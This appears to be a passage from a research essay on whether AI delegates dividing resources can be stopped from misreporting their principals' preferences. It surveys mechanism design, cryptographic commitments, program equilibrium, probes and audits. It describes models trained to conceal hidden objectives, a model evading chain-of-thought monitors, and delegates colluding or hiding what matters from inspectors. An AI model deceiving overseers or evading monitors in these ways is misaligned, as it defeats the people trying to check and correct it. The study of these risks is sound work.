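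The harder problem is getting anyone to run the test once the reports are in. If the threat has worked, A has been honest and the test will find nothing, so B would rather save the money. Even if A has lied, exposing the lie under the milder penalty would reduce B's score from 50.5 points to 50, because the parties would fall back on half of each region. The test is valuable to B only because A expects it, so B has to be bound to run it before A reports. Ball and Kattwinkel assume this kind of commitment.

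### Are preferences like capabilities?

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a preliminary paper from September, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply partial verification to AI systems whose preferences and capabilities are both unknown. A designer gathers evidence by testing a system, then decides what to reward or permit. They assume that a system can hide capabilities but not fake them, so a strong system can do badly on a test on purpose, but a weak one can't do well. This assumption satisfies the nested range condition, and they prove a version of the revelation principle in which the system reports honestly and then acts as recommended.

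In one of their examples, the designer doesn't know a system's capability or bias and limits how far it can go. If more capable systems are less biased, testing works as well as knowing both. A system that proves it is capable also shows that it should get a looser limit, and a less capable, more biased system can't imitate it. If more capable systems are more biased, testing works no better than setting a single limit for all systems. The designer would want to restrict the more capable systems more tightly, but they could avoid this by deliberately performing worse on the test.

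So in this example the designer learns about preferences only through their link with capabilities. In another example, all systems are equally capable and differ only in their preferences. In that case, Bergemann and colleagues assume that every type can submit every report, so any system can claim any preferences.

The same limit applies to indirect evidence about a party's valuation. Ball and Kattwinkel describe a seller who can verify that a buyer is a student but not what the buyer would pay. Similarly, B might verify that A's industry runs on heavy elements, which are more common in Y. B would then learn something about A's valuation, but only to the extent that industry and taste are correlated. A might also build some of that industry for show if it knew that B was looking.

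Bergemann and colleagues also consider using what agents believe about each other. If different types hold different beliefs, a designer can have each agent report on the others, reward accurate reports, and bring about any outcome. But this requires unlimited rewards that cost nothing, and in fair division any reward to one party comes out of another's share.

Skills are harder to fake than to hide, since a good pianist can play badly but a bad one can't play well. Preferences may not be, because someone who dislikes the piano can still practise every day and praise it to their friends. In fair division, each party's points also have to add up to 100, so hiding a taste for X and faking a taste for Y produce the same report, and a test can't allow one and prevent the other.

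A party can still lose value by acting on a false preference if its choices have real consequences. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, distinguishes verification, which limits the claims a party can support, from monitoring, which produces evidence about its characteristics or behaviour. Trade after the division could serve as monitoring. Suppose A has won nearly all of X by claiming to value X and Y at 51/49, and B offers it 10.5 percent of Y for 10 percent of X. A party whose true values were 51/49 would accept, because it would give up 5.1 points and gain slightly more. A, whose true values are 70/30, would give up 7 points and gain only 3.15.

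If A refuses, it contradicts its own report. If it accepts three such offers to keep up the pretence, it loses 11.6 points, more than it gained by lying. B loses only a quarter of a point on each trade, and nobody has to inspect A or its delegate to get this evidence. But the evidence deters A only if the parties have agreed beforehand on a penalty for refusing. A could also say that its tastes have changed since the division, and its refusal would not show whether that was true.

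## Public commitments and delegates whose code can be read

A *utility function* assigns a number to every possible outcome. A party publicly commits to one when it fixes the function before bargaining starts, in a way that others can check, and has its delegate act on it. Shading was easy for A partly because A learned B's valuation first and then chose 51/49 to fit it. If both parties had to fix their functions before seeing each other's, A would have to guess B's valuation when choosing its own.

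The simplest way to commit is to publish the function, but this may reveal too much. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, give the example of a seller who posts the price that maximizes her profit. A buyer who knows the seller's beliefs about demand can use the price to work out her costs, which may be a trade secret. They show that cryptography makes it possible to commit to a function without publishing it.

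### What cryptography and hardware can prove

A *cryptographic commitment* works like a sealed envelope. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes a sender who first sends a message that fixes a binary digit without revealing it, and later opens the message to prove which digit it was.

In the scheme that Canetti and colleagues use, everyone knows a prime number q and two random numbers, g and h. A would write its 70 points for X in binary, as 1000110. For each digit, A picks a secret exponent r and sends the remainder after dividing gʳ by q if the digit is 0, or hʳ by q if it is 1. Suppose q is 7, g is 2 and h is 4, and A sends the number 4. The digit could be 0, because 2² = 4, or 1, because 4¹ = 4, so B cannot tell which it is. With such a small prime, A could also cheat by later claiming either digit and revealing an exponent that fits. With a very large prime, A could cheat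 only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

If A and B both commit before either opens, neither can adapt its report to the other's. One of them might still refuse to open after seeing the other's valuation. The parties could agree that a refusal means splitting each region equally, which is worse for both than an honest division. But this also makes shading safer. If both shaded, a party that sees it is about to get 41.7 points can refuse to open and get 50 instead. A harsher penalty for refusing would remove that option. With either penalty, the commitment only shows that A fixed its report earlier, and that report could still be false.

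A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a protocol by Canetti and colleagues, the organizer of a division or an auction commits to a hidden rule and proves that it has some desirable property, such as that nobody gains by lying. After the participants report, the organizer announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the hidden rule. A delegate could similarly commit to a utility function and prove that each of its decisions follows from that function, without revealing it. These guarantees assume that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem and that nobody has vastly more computing power than expected. The second assumption looks less safe if the parties want to keep secrets from rivals who will soon own galaxies and could use those resources to build computers.

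*Hardware attestation* addresses the worry that A might show B one program and run another. A chip holds a secret key installed by its manufacturer, and uses it to sign a fingerprint of the program it has loaded. B checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code it examined. B has to trust the manufacturer, and rival powers may not trust each other's chips. B also has to believe that A, who has the chip, hasn't extracted the key.

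Canetti and colleagues say the proofs in their simplest examples, such as a seller with a hidden price, could run on a smartwatch. But those proofs cover a handful of comparisons. A large neural network performs billions of multiplications for every word it writes, and a proof that its output follows from its parameters has to account for all of them. The smartwatch examples are therefore a poor guide to how much computation such a proof would take.

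The parties could avoid most of this computation by proving less. Adjusted winner takes only a few lines of arithmetic, so a delegate could commit to a list of points and prove, with little computation, that the division follows from the list. However, that proof would not show that the network produced the list.

Zero-knowledge proofs also have a limit that faster computers won't remove. Each proof establishes only one formal statement, so, as Canetti and colleagues point out, people first need to know exactly what they want proved. A proof can show that a division follows from A's list, but not that the list is what A wants, because nobody has a mathematical description of what A wants to compare with the list. A could commit to 51/49, prove that the division follows from it, and run the whole delegate on a chip that attests to the code. All of these checks would succeed, and B would still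 get 50.5 points.

### Programs that read each other

Delegates that can read each other's code can make their behaviour depend on it. A *program equilibrium* is a stable choice of programs that read each other's code before they act. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004, using the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version used in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Each player gets more points by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect.

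Now suppose each player submits a program to decide for it, and each program receives the other's code as input. Tennenholtz's program works like this:

1. Compare the other program's code with its own.
2. If the two are identical, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

If both players submit this program, each copy finds a match and both players get 2 points. If one player switches to any other program, the programs no longer match, so the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium.

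The program is brittle because a single extra space in the code breaks the match. Later researchers designed one that instead searches all proofs up to some maximum length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit this program, since a sound proof system never proves that a defector will cooperate.

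It is less obvious what happens when the program meets its own copy. Each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular. A result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem resolves this. It says that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P:

□(□P → P) → □P, where □ means "it is provable that".

Let P be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. If P has a short enough proof, the program will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. This implication is provable from the program's code, so by Löb's theorem P is provable too. Both copies therefore find a proof and cooperate. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the argument still works when the program can only search for proofs up to a fixed length, as long as that length is large enough.

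Another approach, from Caspar Oesterheld, uses simulation. The program cooperates with some small probability without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and does the same. The small chance of skipping the simulation keeps the two programs from simulating each other forever.

These programs make cooperation possible, but two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues worked out every equilibrium for a library of eight programs and found some with full cooperation, some with none and one with partial cooperation. They then simulated populations in which higher-scoring programs spread, and every population ended up cooperating fully.

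### "I'll be honest if you are"

In fair division, the corresponding promise is to report honestly if the other side does. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) studies promises of this form, such as "I go on vacation if you go." If two people both say this, they can keep their promises by both going or by both staying at home. When more than one outcome fits the promises, Bastianello and Ismail select one that everyone likes at least as much as the others, if there is one. For A and B, that would be mutual honesty, which gives each of them 58.3 points instead of 41.7. But if one person promises to do whatever the other does, and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome fits both promises. In the paper's main model, both people then get the worst payoff in the game.

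Suppose each delegate reports honestly to a copy of itself but shades its report against any other program, A's to 51/49 and B's to 69/31. A party that switched to a different program could then get at most about 51 points, so both would do better by staying honest.

Results other than honesty can also be stable. Bastianello and Ismail prove that conditional promises between two players can sustain any outcome that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself. If the players choose only between honesty and these particular lies, being honest guarantees A 50.4 points and B 50.5, so the outcomes in which only one of them shades also qualify. If A could convince B that its delegate would shade no matter what, B could do little better than report honestly.

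A bigger problem is that two honest delegates with different valuations aren't copies of each other. If A's delegate contains the valuation 70/30 and B's contains 50/50, a strict comparison would make them shade against each other. Their programmers could store the valuations separately and have the delegates compare only the rest of the code. But then A could store a false valuation of 51/49 and its delegate would still match, because the instruction to report the stored valuation is the same whether or not that valuation is true.

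### Disclosing only to those who disclose

DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional disclosure extends program equilibrium to players with private information. Each player submits a device that examines the other's device, then decides how to act and whether to disclose its player's type. If the other player uses the agreed device, it discloses the type and carries out the agreed plan. If the other player uses anything else, it discloses nothing to that player and takes the action that keeps that player's payoff lowest. It must withhold the type because a cheat might use it to avoid the punishment.

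DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it would expect under punishment. For A and B, these outcomes would include the honest division.

But the proof relies on the assumption that nobody can disclose a false type. It doesn't show how to stop A from reporting 70/30 as 51/49, and neither reading the code nor matching it would prevent that.

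The devices in the theorem must match exactly, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also build a program that checks what the other programs do. Like Oesterheld's, it sometimes cooperates unconditionally, which leaves it slightly open to exploitation. If ε is the probability of this at each level of simulation and u is the largest payoff in the game, a cheat can gain no more than

u × ((1 − ε)⁻² − 1).

With u at 100 points and ε at 1 percent, this is about 2 points. The programs must also have no information about how deep in the chain of simulations they are. Otherwise, a program could cooperate whenever another program simulated it and then cheat in the real division. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that each program must also state the probability that it would take each action, so that the others can read these probabilities directly.

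*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical, and that the parties' ways of committing may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton concede much of this, writing that separately trained neural networks may be unable to interpret each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. A party also has to show that the code it shared governs its behaviour, and sharing the code may reveal its valuation before the other side has disclosed anything.

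One of their solutions to the last problem is to keep the valuation and the strategy in separate modules. Another is a secure box in which copies of the two AIs can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only what the two devices decided, and if either tries to send out information that the other's device withheld, the box deletes everything inside. This could work well for AIs that bargain for themselves. But a human principal can't put a copy of themselves in the box, so the other side could only read their delegate.

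### Code that is only partly readable

Most delegates will probably be partly readable. In a second model from Duclaux and colleagues, a program can't see the other player's code but receives a signal that gives a probability for each program the other player might use. It cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a high enough total probability. They call the required total *caution*, and measure transparency by the share of the uncertainty about the other program that the signal removes.

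Among eight short programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. When programs required a probability of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, and full cooperation became possible at 0.48. When they required only 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough if the signals came from similarities in behaviour, and 0.07 if they came from similarities in code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. These numbers are specific to this simple setup and won't carry over to negotiations between neural networks, but they suggest that better inspection could have no effect for a long time and then suddenly make a large difference.

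Duclaux and colleagues also prove a result that bears more directly on shading. Suppose each player can always replace its program with another that looks the same to the opponent but acts however the player likes. The equilibria in which players don't randomize then lead to exactly the same outcomes as if nobody could read any code. So if A can replace 70/30 with 51/49 without changing anything B sees, B's delegate can't make its own honesty depend on A's, however much of A's other code B can read.

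Testing has the same weakness. If B sees only how A's delegate answers certain test questions, A can make the delegate behave differently on everything else. Tests deter this only if the delegate can't tell them apart from the actual negotiation.

Other researchers have avoided the opacity of neural networks by having AI systems write their strategies as ordinary code. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, give a language model the code of another agent's strategy and ask it to write the best response. The model then revises its code using its scores and the results of software tests. They report that this works in several simple coordination games and in a grid world where agents gather food together. They credit the first use of language models to read strategies in this way to Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, who presented a study of language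 models in open-source games at NeurIPS 2025.

This makes program equilibrium more practical, because a language model can recognize that two differently written programs do the same thing. However, the model's reading is a judgement, not a proof, and a hostile programmer could write code to mislead it. The tasks in Lin and colleagues' experiments also reward agents for cooperating, so they give little evidence about what happens when one side gains by deceiving the other. Finally, only the strategy that the language model wrote is readable. If A's delegate writes a short program that reports 51/49, B can understand the program fully and still not know why the delegate chose those numbers.

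### When only one side is readable

If B can read A's delegate but A can't read B's, B can report 69/31 against an honest A. A then gets 50.4 points and B gets 64.0. Such unequal access could arise unintentionally, for example if A's delegate is a short program and B's is a large neural network. Even with equal access, a party with better tools for interpreting neural networks would learn more.

A player can sometimes gain by revealing its plans, even if the other player reveals nothing. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) describes a game in which the first player chooses the branch with the highest guaranteed payoff. The second player truthfully reveals what it would do if the first player went left. This raises the first player's guaranteed payoff on the left, so it goes left, and the second player gets 3 points instead of 2. With slightly different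 payoffs, the same revelation changes nothing.

Unlike an honest A, which reveals what it wants, this player reveals what it will do. If A's delegate visibly reports 51/49 whatever B does, B can't do much better than be honest, and A gets 69.3 points. Readable code would help A here by making the threat credible. B has the same reason to build a readable delegate whose report is fixed, and if both do so before either has read the other's code, they get 41.7 points each. Readable code could therefore lead both players to race to commit first.

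Mutual disclosure avoids some of this. The parties could exchange sealed commitments to their delegates' full code, including the valuations, and open them only once each party has received the other's commitment. Neither could then rewrite its delegate after reading the other's.

The principals also need to be able to read the delegates. Duclaux and colleagues study cooperation between programs partly because they worry that AI systems that understand each other may collude against the people relying on them. If A's and B's delegates can read each other but A and B can't read either delegate, the delegates might agree on a division that suits their own objectives.

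### An intermediary that publishes only the division

A and B could instead send their valuations to an intermediary, who would apply adjusted winner and announce only the result. Neither party would see the other's valuation in time to exploit it.

The result would still reveal a lot about B's report. If A reports 70 points for X and the intermediary awards it 5/6 of X, A can work out that B reported 50. With many regions, A would learn less, because it could infer only one equation and some inequalities about B's points. A couldn't use this information against B in the present division, but it could in the next one.

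The intermediary might also leak one side's valuation to the other. Canetti and colleagues retell a story about Goethe, who wanted to find out how much his publisher would pay for a poem. He gave his lawyer a secret minimum price and asked the publisher to make an offer. The lawyer told the publisher the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that much. If the intermediary told A about B's valuation, A would gain 11 points. An auditor who checked the division afterwards would find nothing wrong, because adjusted winner does give A nearly all of X when A reports 51/49. To catch the leak, auditors would have to monitor everything the intermediary said to either side before both had reported.

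Cryptography could replace the intermediary with software. Canetti and colleagues compare this software to web browsers, which people trust because a reputable organization writes them and many independent experts audit the code. Each party would need to trust only the software on its own computer. Two rival powers could each have their own experts check the code, or write their own versions.

The protocol from Canetti and colleagues hides the rule, though, and participants still send their reports to whoever runs it. Other cryptographic methods hide the reports. Canetti and colleagues mention a Danish auction of sugar beet growing allowances as a real application, but warn that hiding reports without an intermediary gives participants more possible moves, and therefore more room for threats.

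All of this protects reports from leaking but doesn't check whether they are true. An intermediary checking them would have to inspect the delegates, and would probably be an AI itself. A and B would then have to verify the intermediary. That might be easier if they built it together, since each could watch for tampering from the start.

### Merging instead of dividing

In Dai's proposal for merging, two AIs jointly build a third that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and assets to it. Each needs to verify the new AI only once, during its construction. This seems to Dai much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

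AIs that can modify themselves could also agree to adopt a common utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that they all did. But Dai notes that the process might stop when only two groups were left, because nobody would remain to act as the third party.

The weights need care. Suppose A and B merge, and the new AI can use each region for either party's purposes. If it maximizes a weighted average of their points, small changes in the weights can have drastic effects:

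| Weight on A's utility function | Region X serves | Region Y serves | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 41.7% | B | B | 0 | 100 |
| Between 41.7% and 62.5% | A | B | 70 | 50 |
| Above 62.5% | A | A | 100 | 0 |

Setting each party's weight to its chance of winning a war can leave a party worse off than fighting. If A's chance were 40 percent, it would expect 40 points from fighting for everything and would get nothing from the merger. The division that gives both parties 58.3 points is possible only at a weight of exactly 41.7 percent, where the new AI has no preference about who gets X, so the parties would have to specify the split themselves.

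The jumps disappear if each party cares about the order of magnitude of its total. Weights of 40 and 60 percent then give A 56 points and B 60, and equal weights give the same division as the product rule. But the parties still need to know each other's utility functions to tell which weights are fair. A would have the same reason to misstate its utility function, or even change it, before a merger as before a division.

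A more basic objection is that the AIs may have no explicit utility functions to combine. A trained neural network doesn't normally contain a separate component that assigns a value to each outcome. Its aims may be spread across parameters that also serve many other functions, and averaging the parameters of two networks wouldn't average their aims. Dai anticipated part of this objection, since he had argued earlier that intelligence is more than optimization. He suggested that an AI might first deal with the goals that don't fit the optimization model, such as answering philosophical questions, and then optimize for the rest.

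AIs might be able to merge without writing down their utility functions, by finding the parts of each network that evaluate outcomes and averaging their outputs. AIs whose objectives were easy to separate from the rest of the network might even outcompete the others, because they could merge and stop spending resources on conflict. But finding those parts is no easier for a merger than for an inspection. B could watch the new AI being built to make sure it maximizes the agreed function, but unless someone could read A's utility function out of A's network, B would have to trust A's report of what it contributed.

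## Reading preferences out of a neural network

If A published every number in its delegate's network, B could run an exact copy of the delegate and still not know how much it values region X. A large language model's parameters, or *weights*, are billions of numbers that training adjusted until the model gave the desired outputs, and none of them is labelled as the number of points the delegate gives X.

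The same weights can also produce different preferences under different prompts. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, measured which tasks two open-weight models preferred, then added instructions such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt. The models' choices shifted to match. B would therefore have to inspect everything the delegate reads during the negotiation, as well as its weights.

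### Where an inspector can look

A language model processes text in layers. At each position in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Each layer reads and updates these numbers, and the model uses the final ones to pick the next word. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activations represent.

Some tools look for *features*, which are patterns in the activations that stand for recognizable concepts. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a second network that learns to break the activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduces another tool, the Jacobian lens. It starts by measuring how a small change in a layer's activations affects the final layer:

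J_ℓ = the average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and position t, and the average covers a thousand texts and every position t′ from t onwards. Multiplying a layer's activations by J_ℓ, and then applying the model's own final step for choosing words, gives a score for each word in its vocabulary. The top words are the ones the model is inclined to say, even if it never says them.

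The lens found "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of the systems that graded it, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model inclined to write malicious code. But the basic version finds only concepts that fit a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and the lens can't read most of the model's processing. Anthropic, whose researchers built the lens, reports that when they suppressed the readable part, Claude lost its more complex abilities but still conversed normally. Finding "trick" in a delegate's activations would be a useful warning to B, but B still wouldn't know how many points the delegate gives X.

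A *probe* comes closer, because it is a simple formula that predicts a quantity from the activations:

predicted utility = w · x + b,

where x is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers fitted to examples. Gilg and colleagues had the models choose between pairs of tasks, used the choices to give each task a utility, and fitted a probe on 4,000 tasks. On new tasks, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the utilities was 0.87 for one model and 0.94 for the other. The researchers then pushed one model's activations along w for one task and the opposite way for the other. This moved the chance of its choosing the first task from about 1 percent to about 99 percent, depending on the direction of the push. So the probe had found something that the choice actually depends on.

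However, a probe learns from the model's choices. If A's delegate chose like a party at 51/49 whenever B tested it, B's probe would learn to predict 51/49.

The probe's readings also changed with the character the model was playing. When one model played its usual assistant role, the probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, but under an "evil" persona the order reversed. A probe fitted to the assistant's choices predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of only 0.24. B would therefore need to examine the delegate in the role it will play when it bargains.

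### Whether there is anything stable to read

These tools can find a valuation only if one exists. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence that language models have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then made 23 models choose between pairs of these outcomes, showing each pair in both orders.

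To turn these choices into utilities, they assumed that each outcome's utility varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model picks x about 84 percent of the time. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best fit the choices. If even the best ones fit badly, the model has no coherent ranking.

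Utilities fit the models' preferences better as models got larger. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing by coin flip would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 percent. These models also picked their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time when answering open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire.

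Mazeika's team mostly asked for stated preferences, which had no consequences for the model. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models perform the tasks they chose, and again found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Several models strongly favoured whichever option appeared in a particular position, so the researchers had to correct for this. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' investment choices are also highly transitive, but its estimates of risk preferences differ almost fourfold between model families. When parties divide resources under uncertainty, a delegate might therefore accept gambles that its principal would refuse.

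Forcing a choice can create some of this order. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended, between 48 and 100 percent of stated preferences were neutral, depending on the model. A delegate that didn't care how the regions were divided could therefore appear to have a preference if the inspector gave it no neutral option.

A coherent ranking may also have little influence on behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94 percent of the choices they had set aside for testing. They then told each of seven models that a sponsor would fund some outcome if the model's essay, translation or other writing won a competition. Judges preferred the writing done for a high-utility outcome 51 percent of the time, no better than chance. When the models were simply urged to try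 hard, their writing won 77 percent of comparisons.

This result is less damaging for fair division than it first seems, because accepting or rejecting a proposed division is a choice between outcomes, and the fitted utilities predict such choices well. The result matters more if a delegate has to work hard to find a good deal, since it suggests that the delegate's measured preferences won't motivate that work.

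### A ranking is too coarse

Even a stable ranking wouldn't reveal whether A's delegate was shading, because a delegate that values X and Y at 70/30 and one that values them at 51/49 both rank X above Y. B needs to know the delegate's exchange rate between X and Y. The 70/30 delegate would give up all of Y for anything more than 43 percent of X, while the 51/49 delegate would demand more than 96 percent. An inspector could offer a series of such trades with different shares of X and see at what share the delegate starts to accept.

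But exchange rates are much less stable than rankings. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no surrounding task. The ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Exchange rates typically differed by a factor of 1.55 between two contexts.

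The lie that won A 11 points, going from 70/30 to 51/49, changes the exchange rate by a factor of 2.24. The median variation across contexts was larger than that. Even a factor of 1.55 would turn 70/30 into 60/40. B would struggle to tell such variation from shading, and A could present its delegate in whichever context gave the numbers most favorable to A.

These results are compatible with those of Mazeika's team, who found that the utilities they measured were robust to changes such as rephrasing, translation and different labels for the options. Trhlik and colleagues also found that rephrasing had little effect. In one model, rephrasing significantly changed 10 percent of the country rankings they compared, while switching the writing task changed 37 percent. Using bigger models may not solve the problem, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the smallest model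 was the least. But the outcomes included deaths averted and sums of money, and nobody had trained the models to hold a particular valuation, so a delegate built for one negotiation could be more consistent.

Asking for numbers directly causes other problems. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of what a person wanted in a flight, apartment or hotel room. They asked some questions about the most the person would pay for one item, and others about the price change that would make the person indifferent between two offers. If U(x) and U(y) are the values of two items with prices p and q, the answer to the second kind of question should be

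[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p].

The answers to the two kinds of question often disagreed, and averaging over repeated answers didn't fix this. A delegate with this problem might declare 70/30 and then refuse to swap all of Y for half of X. B couldn't tell whether the delegate was lying or just inconsistent. Ford and colleagues add that even consistent answers wouldn't prove that the model had understood the person.

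*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that some inconsistency in a model's preferences arises because the model contains several rankings. If so, averaging a delegate's answers could give B a valuation that the delegate never uses. B would do better to find out which ranking the delegate uses in the negotiation.

The results also depend on which tests are chosen. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, 2025) examined studies of whether language models share the values of particular cultures, and showed that narrow experiments and selective evidence can give an incomplete picture. A could run a hundred tests and publish the five that made its delegate look best, so B should choose the tests.

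### Audits for hidden objectives

An inspector could look for signs that a delegate is hiding something instead of trying to measure its whole valuation. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that graded it and to conceal this objective. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The team that failed could only query the model, while the others could also study its weights and training data. A party that wants a serious audit should therefore ask for the training data as well as the finished delegate.

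*AuditBench* repeats this kind of exercise on a larger scale. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to disclose it. An AI investigator questions a model and then submits ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counts as a success if any guess is right.

With ordinary chat access, the investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0 percent. Tools that read the model's activations did worse than this tool, though some helped in particular cases. With sparse autoencoders, for example, the investigator detected one model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. The investigator sometimes drew the wrong conclusion even when it had good evidence.

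The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all tools, it was 51.3 percent for the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent for the hardest.

To apply these rates to fair division, suppose they were the chances of catching A when it reports 51/49, and that a caught party receives half of each region. A would get 58.3 points by being honest, and deterring it from misreporting would take a detection rate of about 57 percent.

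| Audit result in *AuditBench* | Success rate | A's average points from shading |
|---|---|---|
| Best tool, easiest models | 86.6% | 52.6 |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 58.1 |
| All tools, easiest models | 51.3% | 59.4 |
| Chat access only, all models | 35.5% | 62.5 |
| All tools, hardest models | 22.2% | 65.0 |

The best tool would only just deter A on average, and a party that knew which delegates were hardest to audit would build one of those. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger investigator might detect more hidden objectives. But the models it investigated were also far weaker than today's best, and stronger models might hide theirs better.

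The success rates also don't account for false alarms, because every model in *AuditBench* has a hidden behaviour. An investigator that always makes ten guesses would wrongly accuse every honest delegate of something. One tool, which altered activations to make models more honest, often led them to report faults they didn't have.

Anyone designing a division rule that punishes parties needs to know this error rate. Suppose 10 delegates out of 100 are shading, and an audit catches 58 percent of them but wrongly accuses 20 percent of the honest ones. It would accuse about 6 shaders and 18 honest delegates, so about three-quarters of the parties the rule punished would be innocent.

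### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text, called the *chain of thought*, is the easiest evidence to read. If A's delegate wrote that it should claim 51 points because B was at 50, B wouldn't need a probe. A 2025 paper co-authored by several OpenAI researchers describes the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee AI, according to Gizmodo. Caution is needed partly because a model doesn't have to write down everything that influences its answer.

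This evidence became weaker in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, says Astra has more control over its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI pushed it to. Yet it seemed better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour, and OpenAI found no evidence that it hid messages in innocent-looking text. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

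Astra behaves differently when told to evade monitors than it does otherwise, which is reassuring for OpenAI but much less so in fair division. OpenAI wants its monitors to work, whereas A trains and instructs the delegate and may benefit if B's monitors fail.

### The incentive to look readable

An honest delegate has good reason to let B read it, since B might otherwise refuse to deal. But a delegate that shades has even more reason to appear readable, because A gets 69.3 points instead of 58.3 if the delegate passes inspection. B therefore learns nothing from A's openness unless a shading delegate would have trouble imitating that openness.

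Partial understanding may not be enough. Suppose B's experts can explain 95 percent of a delegate's network, find nothing wrong, and assume the rest is harmless. If A knows which 95 percent they can explain, it can put whatever matters in the other 5 percent. Explanations from A or its delegate don't help much, because a dishonest party could offer the same ones. B's approval protects B only if it depends on whether the delegate would shade.

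Even a good audit provides only modest reassurance. Suppose B initially thinks A is equally likely to be honest or shading, and the audit never flags an honest party. If the audit catches 58 percent of shaders, a clean result raises the probability that A is honest from 50 to 70 percent. If it catches 22 percent, the probability rises only to 56 percent. Those catch rates come from models that nobody had built to pass this audit, so they could fall once A knows how B will inspect its delegate.

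There is also a more general argument against inspection. If B's experts understood neural networks well enough to verify everything that mattered about A's delegate, they could probably help build a delegate that both sides trusted from the start. Inspecting a rival's opaque network might then be the harder way to reach the same result. This argument isn't conclusive, because checking something can be much easier than making it, as with a long mathematical proof. But a trained network, unlike a proof, isn't designed for others to check step by step.

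### Delegates built to be readable

The parties could agree to negotiate only through delegates designed to be readable. A would have to build a delegate that B could explain with its own tools, and B could reject any delegate it didn't fully understand. This is easier for human principals than for AIs that bargain for themselves, because a government can replace its delegate, but an opaque AI may be unable to make itself readable without changing its preferences.

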